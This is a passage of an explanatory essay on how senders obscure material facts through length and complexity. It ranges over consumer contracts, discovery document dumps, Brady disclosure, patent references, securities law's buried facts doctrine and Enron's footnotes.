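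People who did read online terms would often struggle to understand them. Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, applied the Flesch reading ease test and a closely related test to the sign-in wraps of the 500 most popular American websites that used them. The average agreement was about as hard to read as an academic journal article, and 498 of the 500 missed the recommended score for consumer information, according to the ABA Journal's *99% of website sign-up contracts are unreadable, study finds*. *Why a New Deal Must Address the Readability of U.S. Consumer Contracts* reports that contracts from large retailers, software companies, banks and card issuers were at least six school grades above the reading level of the average American adult.

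Benoliel and Becher argue that companies have no general duty to write readable contracts, although courts presume that consumers read them. Making terms harder to read therefore does little to weaken a company's position in court, as long as the link to them stays visible.

The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, whose work Jotwell reviews, doubts that such formulas reliably measure readability. The argument about the one-sided duty depends on the agreements being hard for ordinary readers to understand, not on their exact scores. A comprehension test would be better evidence of that difficulty.

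### Limits on what a hidden term can do

American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is *unconscionable*. California courts require some unfairness both in how the parties made the contract (procedural) and in what the term provides (substantive), but they require less of one kind when there is more of the other.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule to an almost illegible document in the case of Evangelina Fuentes, who had five minutes to complete a packet of papers when she applied for a job at a car dealership. She spent most of that time on the application form. The packet included an arbitration clause of about 900 words, squeezed into three inches of blurry type, with one sentence of 214 words. At 250 words a minute, the clause alone would have taken more than three and a half minutes to read in clear print. The court found a high degree of procedural unfairness. But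 it held that tiny print cannot make a fair term unfair, so illegibility only requires judges to examine the content more closely. It sent the case back without deciding whether the clause was enforceable or whether Fuentes had made a valid contract at all. The Chief Justice dissented and would have ordered arbitration (Ettinger, 2026).

This protects people from buried terms that are also one-sided, but not from a term that is fair in the abstract but would have changed the reader's decision, which is enough to make it a material fact. Preston adds that people who admit they read a contract have no hope of arguing that it is unconscionable, so the law rewards not reading. That seems too strong for California, where every take-it-or-leave-it contract counts as procedurally unfair to some degree, though someone who has read a contract can hardly claim to be surprised by its terms.

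Some courts also require special notice of surprising terms. In *Parker*, Lord Justice Bramwell imagined a cloakroom ticket that made customers forfeit £1,000 if they left their goods for more than 48 hours, and thought they would not be bound by it. More than a century later, in *Interfoto v. Stiletto*, an advertising agency returned 47 photographic transparencies about two weeks late and was billed £3,783.50 under a printed condition that charged £5 a day for each one. The English Court of Appeal cut the charge sharply because the supplier had not fairly drawn attention to such an unusual term. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, has a related rule that excludes a standard term if the company had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the contract had they known about the term. American courts have used this rule mainly for insurance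 policies.

European law puts more weight on content. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, even if the consumer clicked "I agree". Companies must also write their terms in plain, intelligible language. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Kásler* (2014) that consumers must be able to work out what a term could cost them, not just follow its grammar. These rules apply to each term separately, however, so a contract made up of hundreds of fair and clear terms can still be far longer than most consumers will read.

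In "The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law" (2014), Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz propose warning people only about terms they don't expect. They argue that mistaken beliefs about a contract cause the harm, and that someone who guesses the terms correctly isn't harmed by not reading them. A large seller would survey its customers to learn what they think the contract provides. It would then put the terms that are worse than customers expect in a standard warning box and leave the rest in the full text.

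Older adults could read a 100-word box in the half minute they typically spent on NameDrop's terms. The scheme depends on honest surveys, though, and sellers would have an interest in slanting them. It also protects people only from terms they don't expect. If every company in an industry adopts the same harsh term and customers come to expect it, companies no longer have to warn about it.

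## Document dumps in litigation

People in a lawsuit can deal with long documents better than consumers can, because they usually have lawyers to read for them and a judge they can complain to if the other side sends too much. American judges have therefore had to decide many times whether a large disclosure amounted to concealment.

In *discovery*, the stage of an American civil case before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A request lists categories, such as all emails about a certain contract, and the other side must search its files and hand over what fits, which lawyers call a *production*. The producing side knows its own files and would rather the opponent missed the most damaging ones. Withholding a damaging email breaks the rules, but sending it along with 100,000 others may not. Lawyers call a large production a *document dump* when much of it is irrelevant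 or unorganized.

### Rule 34 and the "usual course of business"

The main safeguard is Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34* reprints. Unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise, a party must either produce documents "as they are kept in the usual course of business" or organize and label them to match the categories in the request. If the request doesn't specify a form for electronic files, the party must produce them in the form in which it ordinarily maintains them or in a "reasonably usable" form. According to a Maine Judicial Branch note on the state's version of the rule, the federal rule gained the requirement on how documents are organized in 1980, to stop parties from deliberately mixing critical documents with others.

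The usual-course option saves the producing party the cost of sorting. It can also help the recipient, because a folder labeled with an engineer's name and a project number shows where a document came from. But it helps the recipient only if the files were already in some sensible order. A company that has thrown its old papers into a warehouse could give its opponent access to them unsorted, and any company could claim that the folders it sends are the ones it uses.

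*Recent Decisions Limit "Usual Course" Production Under Rule 34* (Wharton, Johnson and Betta, 2009) describes two rulings that narrowed the option to produce documents as they are kept in the usual course of business. In one, the Ak-Chin Indian Community sued the federal government over its management of the tribe's assets. The government offered records from a central archive, which had rearranged and indexed them, but the index couldn't reliably show which tribe a document concerned or which office it came from. The court ruled that documents in storage are "kept in the usual course of storage" and ordered the government to label them according to the request each one answered. Archived records would still qualify if the archive had preserved their original order.

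In the other case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued David Stockman and other executives of Collins & Aikman, a car-parts maker. Stockman made 54 requests for documents, and the SEC replied with its whole investigative file of 1.7 million documents, except the privileged ones. Nelson and Simek (2011), in *Data Dumps*, put the file at 10.6 million pages. The SEC argued that Stockman could search it as easily as its own staff could. Judge Scheindlin held that an investigation is a one-off undertaking, not a routine activity with regular record-keeping, so the SEC had no "usual course of business" to rely on and had to organize the documents by request.

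A federal court in Nevada was less strict with a government agency. According to K&L Gates' *FTC v. Johnson* (2012), the court accepted a production from the Federal Trade Commission that had labels on only some documents, because it came with a searchable database and an index of each document's source, description and date range. A search function alone may not be enough. K&L Gates' *Court Directs Plaintiff to Provide a Table of Contents or Index* (2006) describes a case in which a plaintiff scanned 41 boxes of paper onto CDs and argued that keyword search made them easier to use than paper with an index. The court still ordered the plaintiff to provide an index.

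### Forty-one thousand pages and thirty boxes

A dispute over who owned three patents for air-monitoring equipment shows how the rule works in an ordinary case. Two related companies, the Ventures, sent their opponent, James Barrett, about 41,000 pages on a flash drive and by email. The files were in folders, without an index, a table or anything to show whose files they had been. Reading them at one page a minute would take one person about 17 working weeks.

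The Ventures argued that Barrett's lawyer had agreed by telephone to take the documents in bulk, as PDFs or in their original formats, but Barrett denied it. In *Venture Corporation Ltd. v. Barrett*, Magistrate Judge Grewal (2014) found little evidence of such an agreement and held that it would not have helped the Ventures much anyway, because agreeing on a file format does not remove the separate duty to produce documents in their usual order or label them. The Ventures also had to prove that they had produced the files in their usual order, and they offered no evidence of this. Grewal expected to see at least which company each file came from, if not which employee.

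The judge gave the Ventures 21 days to label each document or supply this information about its source, and to add searchable text and data such as dates and authors. He refused to make them pay Barrett's legal costs, because Barrett had wrongly insisted that the rule always requires labels and had waited too long to complain. By then Barrett had questioned several witnesses under oath without an organized set of documents. A party that loses this kind of dispute may only have to produce its documents properly, some months late.

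Michael Flynn, a lawyer representing himself as the plaintiff in another Nevada case, fared worse. He offered to let the defendants copy everything he had from an earlier lawsuit. Sidley's *Flynn v. Love* recounts that this material filled 30 boxes "in a storage shed in an unspecified location". Magistrate Judge Baldwin told Flynn to search the boxes himself, organize the relevant documents and identify which request each one answered. Flynn then sent files that combined many documents, including a 2,625-page PDF. In March 2023 the judge gave him 30 days to produce the documents properly, ordered him to pay the defendants' legal fees for the motion and warned that further failures could end his case.

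### When a large production is only large

Irrelevant documents are a clearer sign of a dump than a high page count. In *Raymond James & Associates, Inc. v. 50 North Front St. TN, LLC* (Pham, 2020), the judge had ordered a property company to search its email for a set list of terms, review the results and hand over the relevant ones. The company checked only for privileged messages and sent the rest, about 800,000 pages. Of the first hundred documents, 49 were completely irrelevant by the recipient's count, which the company didn't appear to dispute. They included emails about renovations to a tattoo parlor in Ohio. The judge ruled that the company should pay for at least part of its opponent's review. He left the amount open because the company argued that keyword searches would have been cheaper than hiring lawyers to read every document.

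Handing over many documents carelessly can also hurt the sender. Nelson and Simek describe a 2010 case in which a manufacturer admitted that nearly 30% of what it handed over was irrelevant, including car manuals and personal photographs. It had also handed over thousands of confidential messages with its lawyers. The judge found the manufacturer's review of the documents so unreasonable that the company lost the right to keep those messages private. A software fault may have caused part of the problem, so this looks more like inadvertent opacity than a deliberate tactic.

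In *Murphy v. Piper*, a judge refused to call the largest production in these civil cases after the SEC's a dump. The plaintiffs were suing the head of Minnesota's Department of Human Services. On May 8, 2018, with 38 days left to question witnesses, they received 169,476 documents, or 2,599,281 pages, 72% of everything the department had produced. Reading it all in that time, at a page a minute for eight hours a day, would have taken more than 140 people working every day.

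Thorson (2018), the magistrate judge in *Murphy et al v. Minnesota Department of Human Services et al*, rejected the plaintiffs' request for sanctions. She saw no evidence that the department had meant to mix irrelevant documents with relevant ones. The production seemed to match the requests, and a cover letter explained which requests some of the documents answered. The plaintiffs had fought for documents going back to 2009 and knew that more were coming, but had never asked how many or sought more time to question witnesses. She suggested that the lesson for them was "be careful what you ask for, you just might get it." But the department could have warned them earlier, and she thought both sides were at fault.

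The ruling is reasonable about blame but does not solve the problem of having too much to read. The plaintiffs lost partly because they could not name any document they needed to ask a witness about, but a party that says it has too much to read will often be unable to say what it missed. At the hearing, 66 days after the production arrived, the plaintiffs still had not reviewed it.

Judges in these cases counted it against the sender if nobody had checked the documents for relevance, if nothing showed where the files came from, or if the sender had ignored an earlier order. They were more forgiving if the documents matched the requests and the recipient had demanded a broad search or left the format and timing vague. In a New York case described in Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2023), for instance, a plaintiff who had not specified a format could not make the defendants send everything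 again as searchable text. Intent matters more in criminal cases than under Rule 34, which does not require proof of a plan to conceal. Judge Grewal found a violation without deciding whether there had been such a plan.

### Favorable evidence in criminal cases

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors, unlike civil litigants, violate the Constitution if they suppress evidence that favors the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result, so many facts that a defense lawyer would like to weigh don't count.

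Prosecutors can avoid accusations of suppressing evidence by giving the defense everything. They largely did this in the case against Jeffrey Skilling and two other executives of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The defendants complained that the government had buried them in more than 80 million pages. One person working full-time and reading a page a minute would need about 670 years to read them all.

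The trial judge ruled on these complaints in *United States v. Causey* and denied the defendants' motions (Lake, 2005). Prosecutors had picked out about 300,000 pages of "hot documents" that they considered central to either side's case, which would take one person about two and a half years to read. They had also supplied indexes, opened their database to the defense and promised to identify any favorable evidence they found. Defense lawyers had told the court that they had narrowed their review to between 5 and 7 million documents. The judge added that *Brady* protects the fairness of a trial and doesn't give defendants a general right to have evidence sorted for them beforehand.

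After his conviction, Skilling raised the point again with the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. He argued that the file, which the court put at several hundred million pages, would have taken scores of lawyers years of round-the-clock work to review, and that handing it over had therefore suppressed any favorable evidence in it. The court rejected this argument in 2009. Prosecutors in that circuit generally have no duty to point out favorable items in a file they have turned over, and these prosecutors had supplied search tools, indexes and the hot documents. The judges also thought the government was no better placed than Skilling to find favorable evidence in the file, and they saw no sign that it had hidden any there.

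But the Fifth Circuit warned that prosecutors might still break the *Brady* rule if they padded a huge file with pointless material or made it unduly hard to use. They also may not hide an item they know to be favorable in the hope that the defense will never find it. The equal-access argument is the weakest part of the ruling, because prosecutors chose the hot documents and could overlook the value of a document that pointed to a defense they hadn't thought of.

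Some trial judges have required more. Kim's *Buried in Plain Sight* traces these rulings to *United States v. Hsia* (1998), in which a judge in Washington, D.C., held that prosecutors who handed over 600,000 documents also had to identify those they knew to be favorable to the defendant. In 2020 another judge there followed *Hsia* in *United States v. Saffarinia*, where prosecutors had produced about 3.5 million pages in their case against a federal housing official accused of leaving a loan off his financial disclosure forms. In the passage that the tax-law blogger JAT (2020) quotes, the judge based the order on "fundamental fairness" and the court's power to manage its cases.

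A California judge gave more weight to the defendant's circumstances. Scott Salyer, a tomato processor, was in jail awaiting trial and had a small defense team. K&L Gates' *United States v. Salyer* reports that the judge also considered the size of the disclosure and the lack of help from a company or a parallel civil case. He acknowledged that prosecutors generally need not identify items favorable to the defense, but ordered them to do so here. In 2011, however, he refused to make the government help pay for a defense database, according to K&L Gates' *Court Declines to Compel Government to Contribute to Creation of Database*.

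| Case | What prosecutors disclosed | What the judges thought decisive | Did prosecutors have to identify favorable items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hsia* (1998) | 600,000 documents | Prosecutors can't leave the defense to search for items they already know about | Yes, known ones |
| Skilling's appeal (2009) | Several hundred million pages | Search tools, indexes, hot documents, equal access, no sign of bad faith | No |
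| *Salyer* (2010) | A very large electronic file | Volume, a jailed defendant, a small defense team, no outside help | Yes |
| *Saffarinia* (2020) | About 3.5 million pages | Fairness and case management | Yes, known ones |

Kim notes that orders of this kind come mostly from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges, and that the duty covers only evidence prosecutors know is favorable. Prosecutors are likely to know less about a larger file. Those who have read little of it can truthfully deny knowing what it contains, and software that sorts documents for review may put a favorable one among those nobody reads. *Hsia* and the Fifth Circuit's warning both deal with deliberate hiding, which leaves a serious gap, because most favorable evidence in a huge file may have gone unnoticed.

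Deliberate hiding is also hard to prove from the documents alone. In 2020, during the trial of Ali Sadr Hashemi Nejad on charges of violating sanctions on Iran, prosecutors in Manhattan realized that they had not given the defense a bank's letter. One of them suggested waiting a day to "bury it in some other documents", according to WGBH's *Federal Prosecutors Discussed Burying Evidence in Troubled New York Case* (2020). The defense lawyers spotted the letter within an hour, the Associated Press (2021) reported, and prosecutors then told them that they thought the letter had already been produced. The prosecutors denied acting in bad faith. The jury convicted Nejad, but the judge later threw out the verdict and dismissed the charges, with the government's agreement, as ABA Journal's *Incensed judge orders every federal prosecutor in Manhattan to read her decision* recounts. The suggestion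 to bury the letter came to light only because the judge demanded an explanation and prosecutors disclosed their messages.

### Long lists of references in patent applications

Inventors can bury a fact in the same way when they apply for a patent. In the United States, applicants must tell the patent office about earlier work they know of that bears on whether the invention is new and not obvious. If they withhold it to deceive the office, a court can refuse to enforce the patent. This gives them a reason to list everything, and an applicant who fears one reference can list it among hundreds of others.

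Courts have disagreed about whether an applicant can hide a reference by listing it among many others. In *Penn Yan Boats v. Sea Lark Boats* (1972), a federal court in Florida ruled against a boat maker that had put an important earlier patent in a long list without drawing attention to it. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, considered a list of 94 references in *Molins v. Textron* (1995). It accepted that burying an important reference can be evidence of bad faith, but did not find that the people who filed the list meant to deceive anyone. Molins lost the patent because an employee had earlier kept the same reference from the patent office. Five years later, in *Fiskars v. Hunt*, the Federal Circuit stated flatly that an applicant cannot commit this kind of misconduct over a reference that the examiner was given.

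Since *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), a challenger has generally had to prove both a specific intent to deceive and that the patent office would not have granted the patent had it known of the withheld reference. Both are hard to prove when the applicant listed the reference. The office advises applicants to avoid long lists and to highlight the most important items, but does not require them to.

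Since January 2025 the office has charged $200 to applicants who submit more than 50 references over the life of an application. The total rises to $500 above 100 references and to a maximum of $800 above 200. If an examiner spends five minutes on each reference, a list of 201 takes almost 17 hours and a list of 1,000 takes 83, yet both cost the applicant $800. The fee may discourage people from adding marginal references out of caution. It does much less to prevent concealment, because an applicant can still place the one damaging reference among 49 harmless ones without paying the fee, while someone with 300 relevant references pays $800.

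## Buried facts in prospectuses and Enron's footnotes

Investors, unlike patent examiners, can invoke the *buried facts doctrine*. Under this doctrine of American securities law, a court can treat a fact as undisclosed, even though a company stated it, if the company placed it or split it up so that a reasonable shareholder would miss it.

This section mostly concerns documents that companies must give people before they make a decision. A *prospectus* describes a company and the shares or bonds it is selling, and the company generally has to deliver one to buyers if it sells to the American public. A *proxy statement* goes to existing shareholders before they vote, for instance on a merger. Public companies also file quarterly and annual reports with the SEC, and the accounts in those reports end with pages of explanatory notes, usually called footnotes. In all these documents, federal law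 forbids false statements of material fact and the omission of a material fact if leaving it out makes the rest misleading.

### Ladders, mergers and appendices

The Third Circuit clearly stated the buried facts doctrine in *Werner v. Werner* (2001), a family dispute over a ladder company. In 1992 the Werner Company adopted a plan that let its directors award shares to senior managers. Relatives with minority stakes later complained that the company had buried the plan in its reports. Rosenn explained in the *Opinion of the Court* that the doctrine applies when a company hides a fact in a voluminous document, or discloses it in pieces so that a reasonable shareholder cannot see what they add up to. He found that the Werner Company had done neither. It had introduced the plan in a letter to every shareholder and set out the terms in one note to the accompanying annual report. Later reports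 gave the number of shares awarded.

Rosenn contrasted this with *Kohn v. American Metal Climax* (1971), in which the doctrine had succeeded. Shareholders in that case received a 200-page statement about a merger. Page 2 presented an investment adviser's opinion, in bold type, that the deal was fair, but only appendices near the end disclosed the directors' conflicts of interest and the adviser's lack of independence. In *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester Co.* (1977), a prospectus promised shareholders "similar" voting rights at the beginning, then disclosed on its second-to-last page that the offer would greatly dilute those rights. Someone who stopped reading either document early would have missed important facts and also believed something false.

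Another part of the *Werner* ruling is hard to square with the doctrine. Management was about to receive $66 million for its shares in a buyout. Under the original plan, the company could have bought a manager's shares for only the rise in their value since the award. Management deleted that right before the buyout. The proxy statement mentioned the deletion but not how much it was worth to the managers. Rosenn held that the missing figure was immaterial because shareholders could calculate it. For each year's awards, they had to work out

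(share price in 1997 − share price when awarded) × number of shares awarded

and then compare the total with $66 million. They needed the 1991 annual report for the terms, the 1993 and 1994 reports for the number and value of the shares, and the 1997 proxy statement for the rest. The company had sent out those four documents over five and a half years, and it could have spared its shareholders the work by printing one number.

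A Delaware court was stricter, even though the calculation was simpler. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020) describes a takeover in which an affiliate of a financial adviser supplied 40% of the debt. The defendants argued that stockholders could multiply that share by the $14.025 million in financing fees and conclude that the affiliate would collect about $5.6 million. The court rejected the argument, noting that the 40% figure appeared roughly 100 pages into a separate filing that the buyer had made a few months earlier. Werner's shareholders had every figure in their own company's documents, while the Delaware stockholders would have had to search another company's filing for a number they had no reason to suspect was there.

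The SEC made a similar point in a 2004 brief to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. Investors in a Merrill Lynch technology fund complained that nobody had told them Merrill did investment banking for about a third of the companies the fund owned. The trial judge had ruled that Merrill did not have to, because the information was already in public filings. Compiling it had taken the investors' side 245 hours and $7,000 in software charges. Companies and funds were filing more than 100,000 documents a year in the SEC's online database, and the average document had reached 75 pages by 1997. At a page a minute, one person working full-time would need more than 60 years to read one year's filings. The SEC argued that investors could no more be expected to know all this than to know everything in the Library of Congress.

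### Trivial information and plain English

If courts punished companies for every omission, companies would have a reason to print everything. The U.S. Supreme Court confronted this problem in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and its executives had taken the top positions on TSC's board, according to Quimbee. When the two companies proposed a merger, a shareholder complained that their joint proxy statement left out facts about how much control National had over TSC.

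The appeals court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought that standard too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important. It warned that under a lower standard, managers who feared lawsuits might bury shareholders in an "avalanche of trivial information". The higher standard gives companies less reason to do this, but a lawyer who is unsure whether a fact is material can still include it to be safe, just as a patent applicant might list an extra reference.

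The SEC's main answer to difficult prose is its plain-English rule. Since October 1998, companies have had to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, without legal jargon or multiple negatives. The rest of the prospectus must be clear and concise. The SEC tells companies not to copy complicated passages from legal documents without explaining them, or to repeat disclosures in a way that adds length but no information. These requirements are sensible, and they put the plainest writing where most people start reading. But they do not limit the length of a prospectus, so a company can still include 300 minor risks if it describes them clearly.

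### Can investors rely on other people's reading?

Ordinary shareholders may not need to read any of this if professionals do it for them. A fund manager who finds bad news in an appendix can sell her shares or sell *short*, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. Her sales push the price down, so people who have read nothing then buy at a price that reflects the news. This resembles the informed-minority hypothesis about careful shoppers, but the incentive to read is much stronger. A fund that finds a hidden loss can make millions, while someone who studies a software license only makes a better decision about one program.

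Courts accept a version of this argument. Investors who sue over a false statement sometimes claim that it inflated the price everyone paid. The company can respond with the *truth-on-the-market defense*, which holds that the price already reflected the truth. The Second Circuit has required the truth to have reached the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to counteract the misleading statement, as the SEC noted in its brief. A sentence in an appendix would rarely meet that standard unless many professionals had noticed it.

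The market price helps people who trade at it much more than it helps shareholders deciding how to vote. The Werner Company had no market price because one family owned its shares, which an appraiser valued. The argument also assumes that professionals can understand what they read, and Enron gave strong reason to doubt that.

### Enron and its partnerships

Enron did much of its financing through *special purpose entities* (SPEs), companies or partnerships set up for one narrow purpose, such as holding an investment and the debt that paid for it. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could treat an SPE as an outside entity and leave its debts off Enron's own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the SPE and invested, and kept at risk, an amount equal to at least 3% of the SPE's assets. An SPE with $100 million in assets therefore needed only $3 million from an independent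 owner.

Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, created two investment partnerships in 1999, LJM1 and LJM2, which raised money from outside investors and did business with Enron. He ran both while keeping his job, so he had a personal stake in deals with his own employer. LJM2 supplied the outside money for four special-purpose entities (SPEs) known as the Raptors.

Enron used the Raptors to keep losses out of its reported earnings. Suppose Enron's stake in a technology company fell in value from $100 million to $60 million. Enron would normally have to report a $40 million loss. But if a Raptor had contracted to cover any fall, Enron could record a $40 million gain on the contract, which would cancel out the loss. Such a contract gives real protection only if the other party has money of its own. The Raptors depended heavily on Enron's own shares and promises to pay, so Enron was in effect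 insuring itself.

After the scheme unraveled, Enron's board appointed three directors to investigate. Their *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) concluded that such deals had inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. The three were judging a board they belonged to, and they could not force anyone to talk, which Fastow mostly refused to do. But they had access to Enron's records, and they blamed the board's audit committee along with management, the lawyers and the auditors.

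### The footnote in plain language

Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), which included the accounts for 2000, is 63 pages long, so an investor reading a page a minute could finish it in about an hour. Note 16 describes Enron's dealings with partnerships run by one of its top executives, or in the note's words, partnerships "whose general partner's managing member is a senior officer of Enron". The note calls them "the Related Party" and doesn't name them or the executive. A reader could find Fastow's name in the proxy statement, a separate document.

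In another sentence of its accounts, Enron disclosed that it had paid the Raptors $123 million for "share-settled options" on 21.7 million of its own shares. These were puts, options to sell shares at a fixed price, which pay off when the share price falls. Enron didn't distinguish them from options to buy, which pay off when the price rises. It could have written, "We paid $123 million for a contract that makes money if our share price drops."

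Taking the footnotes and proxy statements together, Powers and colleagues found that Enron had disclosed a good deal about these transactions and had left out some of the facts that mattered most:

| Subject | What a careful reader could learn | What the reader could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fastow | He managed the partnerships and was entitled to a share of their profits | How much he gained, which was at least $30 million |
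| The Raptors | Enron gave them its own shares and notes, and recorded about $500 million of revenue from contracts with them in 2000 | Two of them had paid LJM2 $82 million before they began covering Enron's losses |
| Sales of assets to the partnerships | Approximate dollar amounts | Enron bought some of the assets back, sometimes within months |
| Options on Enron's shares | The price and the number of shares | The options paid off if the shares fell |
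| Fairness of the terms | Management considered them reasonable | Nobody appeared to have checked |

The second column contains real warnings. Enron's income before interest, minority interests and taxes was $2.48 billion in 2000. A reader who compared that with the $500 million could see that about a fifth of that income depended on contracts with entities in which an executive's partnership had invested.

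The Raptor transactions would have looked much worse if Enron had disclosed the payments to LJM2. LJM2 had put about $127 million into the four Raptors, and the dates and amounts in the directors' report indicate that it had received $162 million from them by January 2001. The supposedly independent investor had therefore taken out more than it put in, leaving Enron with nearly all the risk.

The plain-English rule did not apply to these footnotes, since it covered only prospectuses. In 2006 the SEC extended it to the parts of annual reports that describe executives' dealings with their own companies, but not to the notes to the accounts. Plainer footnotes would have given Fastow's name and job instead of "the general partner's managing member", but they would still have lacked a number that Enron had decided to leave out.

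### How Enron wrote the disclosures

Enron's corporate accountants drafted each footnote and sent it for review to in-house lawyers, investor-relations staff, the auditor Arthur Andersen and usually the outside law firm Vinson & Elkins. But the deals were so complicated that the reviewers generally deferred to Enron Global Finance, the unit that had arranged them, and added little independent checking. Nobody had a reliable procedure for making sure that the drafts covered every deal.

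Fastow did not want to disclose what he earned. SEC rules required a company to state the amount of an executive's interest in such deals "where practicable". For the 2000 proxy statement, the lawyers reasoned that it was not practicable to calculate his share because most of the transactions were unfinished. One deal, involving shares in the internet company Rhythms NetConnections, ended that spring. For the 2001 proxy statement, the lawyers argued instead that the previous year's statement had already covered that deal.

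Jordan Mintz, the top lawyer at Enron Global Finance, wrote in a memorandum that it was "perhaps, fortuitous" that the deal had spanned two proxy statements. This let Enron rely on a different excuse each year. He also called the decision not to disclose a close call and thought disclosure would arguably have been more cautious. The lawyers reached these decisions without knowing even roughly how much Fastow had made. None of the senior managers, directors or outside lawyers had pressed him for the figure. In 2001, he answered Enron's standard questionnaire for executives by referring to the company's earlier proxy statements, which did not give the amount.

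Enron's assurances about fairness also changed from filing to filing. In 1999 Enron said the terms of the deals were "no less favorable" than those available from outsiders. In its accounts for that year, it called them only "representative", and in its accounts for 2000, "reasonable compared to" what outsiders could have negotiated. On drafts of the 1999 annual report, someone wrote "need positive evidence" and "needs research" beside the claim. Powers and colleagues could not find any steps that Enron, its auditor or its lawyers had taken to support it. Accounting standards allowed a company to claim that such deals were on ordinary commercial terms only if it could substantiate this.

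More than one person told the directors that Enron had worked hard "to say as little as possible" about the LJM deals. Enron's filings are therefore an odd example of a document dump, because the company sought obscurity mostly by being brief and vague. The detail it did supply didn't help much. Even after months of work with Enron's internal records, the directors could not tell which transactions some of the footnotes referred to.

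### Gladwell, Nocera and the students

In January 2007, the year after a jury convicted Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, of fraud, Malcolm Gladwell questioned the case against him in "Open Secrets" in *The New Yorker*. Accounting Today's *The 'Mystery' of Enron* summarizes his distinction between a puzzle, which someone can solve with enough information, and a mystery, which calls for judgment and may get harder with more information. Gladwell considered Enron a mystery. Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007) reprints a passage in which he estimated that Enron had about 3,000 special-purpose entities with perhaps 1,000 pages of paperwork each. He doubted that publishing all three million pages, which would take one person about 25 years to read, would have helped.

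The Yale law professor Jonathan Macey took a similar view in the article, as quoted by Econlib (2007). He thought Enron had come very close to complying with the accounting rules. He said the company had all but announced that it was doing something sleazy in "footnote 42" and invited questions, and nobody asked any. But some people did ask, and commenters on the Econlib post recalled a conference call on which the fund manager Richard Grubman complained that Enron had not provided a cash-flow statement with its quarterly earnings, and Skilling replied with an obscenity.

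Gladwell's best evidence came from six business students at Cornell University who studied Enron for a class in 1998. They used its published accounts and a statistical test for earnings manipulation. They concluded that Enron was taking more risk than its competitors and might be manipulating its earnings, and their 23-page report advised investors to sell. The business school put the report online, but Enron's share price kept rising for another two years.

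The students' work is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the footnotes disclosed enough, because Fastow did not set up the first LJM partnership until June 1999, after they had finished. The students inferred trouble from patterns in the main figures, which were also wrong. Enron later admitted that it had overstated its 1997 profit, reported as $105 million, by $28 million and had left $711 million of debt off that year's balance sheet. A reader of those accounts could suspect manipulation but could not tell how large it was.

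James Chanos, a fund manager who specialized in short selling, told a House committee that he became suspicious of Enron in October 2000 because it was booking estimated future profits immediately (Chanos, 2002, *From 2002*). His firm then read the footnotes on the related-party deals "over and over again" but could not decipher how they affected Enron's finances. He also noticed that executives were selling their shares. A passage of his testimony appears among the comments at Econlib. Sherman, in *Enron*, recounts that Chanos bet against the stock that November and in February 2001 tipped off a reporter at *Fortune*, whose skeptical article came out in March.

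This partly supports the argument that professional readers protect everyone else. Enron's share price roughly halved between the end of 2000 and August 2001, before the company corrected its accounts, although other troubles also weighed on it. But Chanos acted on signs that something was wrong, including the incomprehensible notes. He did not know what Enron had omitted, and other investors evidently had not priced it in either. In October and November 2001 Enron announced large write-downs, restated its accounts and revealed Fastow's gains. Powers and colleagues wrote that these announcements destroyed investors' trust, and Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after the last one. The announcements would not have had that effect if the market had already known what they disclosed.

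Joe Nocera, a business columnist at *The New York Times*, replied to Gladwell that prosecutors had charged Skilling with hiding information. Talking Biz News quotes his example of Enron's broadband business, which reported tens of millions of dollars in revenue but never generated much cash. Skilling once skipped remarks about its troubles that were in his script for a conference call, and no one could have recovered them from the published accounts. Accounting Today adds that Enron never disclosed the illegal side deals behind some of its transactions, and that prosecutors accused Skilling of secretly guaranteeing Fastow's partnerships against losses.

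Nocera's argument about Enron is more convincing than Gladwell's. Gladwell is right that Enron disclosed the partnerships' existence, Fastow's role in them and the approximate size of many deals, and the directors who investigated also rejected the popular description of the partnerships as secret. But Fastow's role was buried for anyone who read only the footnotes, which mentioned a "senior officer" whom readers could identify only by checking the proxy statement. The filings omitted his gains, the buybacks, the payments to LJM2 and the direction of the bet on Enron's shares, so even an investor with unlimited time could not have found them there. The accounts were also false, and the restatement removed $508 million, or 19%, of the profit Enron had reported from 1997 to 2000.

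Gladwell is right that releasing three million pages of paperwork on Enron's 3,000 special-purpose entities would have done investors little good. But they didn't need those pages to understand the LJM deals. Enron could have disclosed the main facts it left out in about half a page.

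## Why a sender may choose length and complexity

Enron's managers preferred obscurity, but a classic economic argument implies that sensible investors can work out what a company is withholding. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published versions of the argument in 1981.

Suppose five people are selling used cars that look alike but are worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. Each owner has an inspection report that proves what the car is worth and can show it for free. If nobody does, buyers offer the average, $6,000. The owners of the $8,000 and $10,000 cars therefore show their reports to get more. The remaining cars are worth $4,000 on average, so the owner of the $6,000 car shows hers too. That lowers the average to $3,000, and the owner of the $4,000 car follows. Only the $2,000 car is left, and buyers know what it is worth even though its owner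 has said nothing. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

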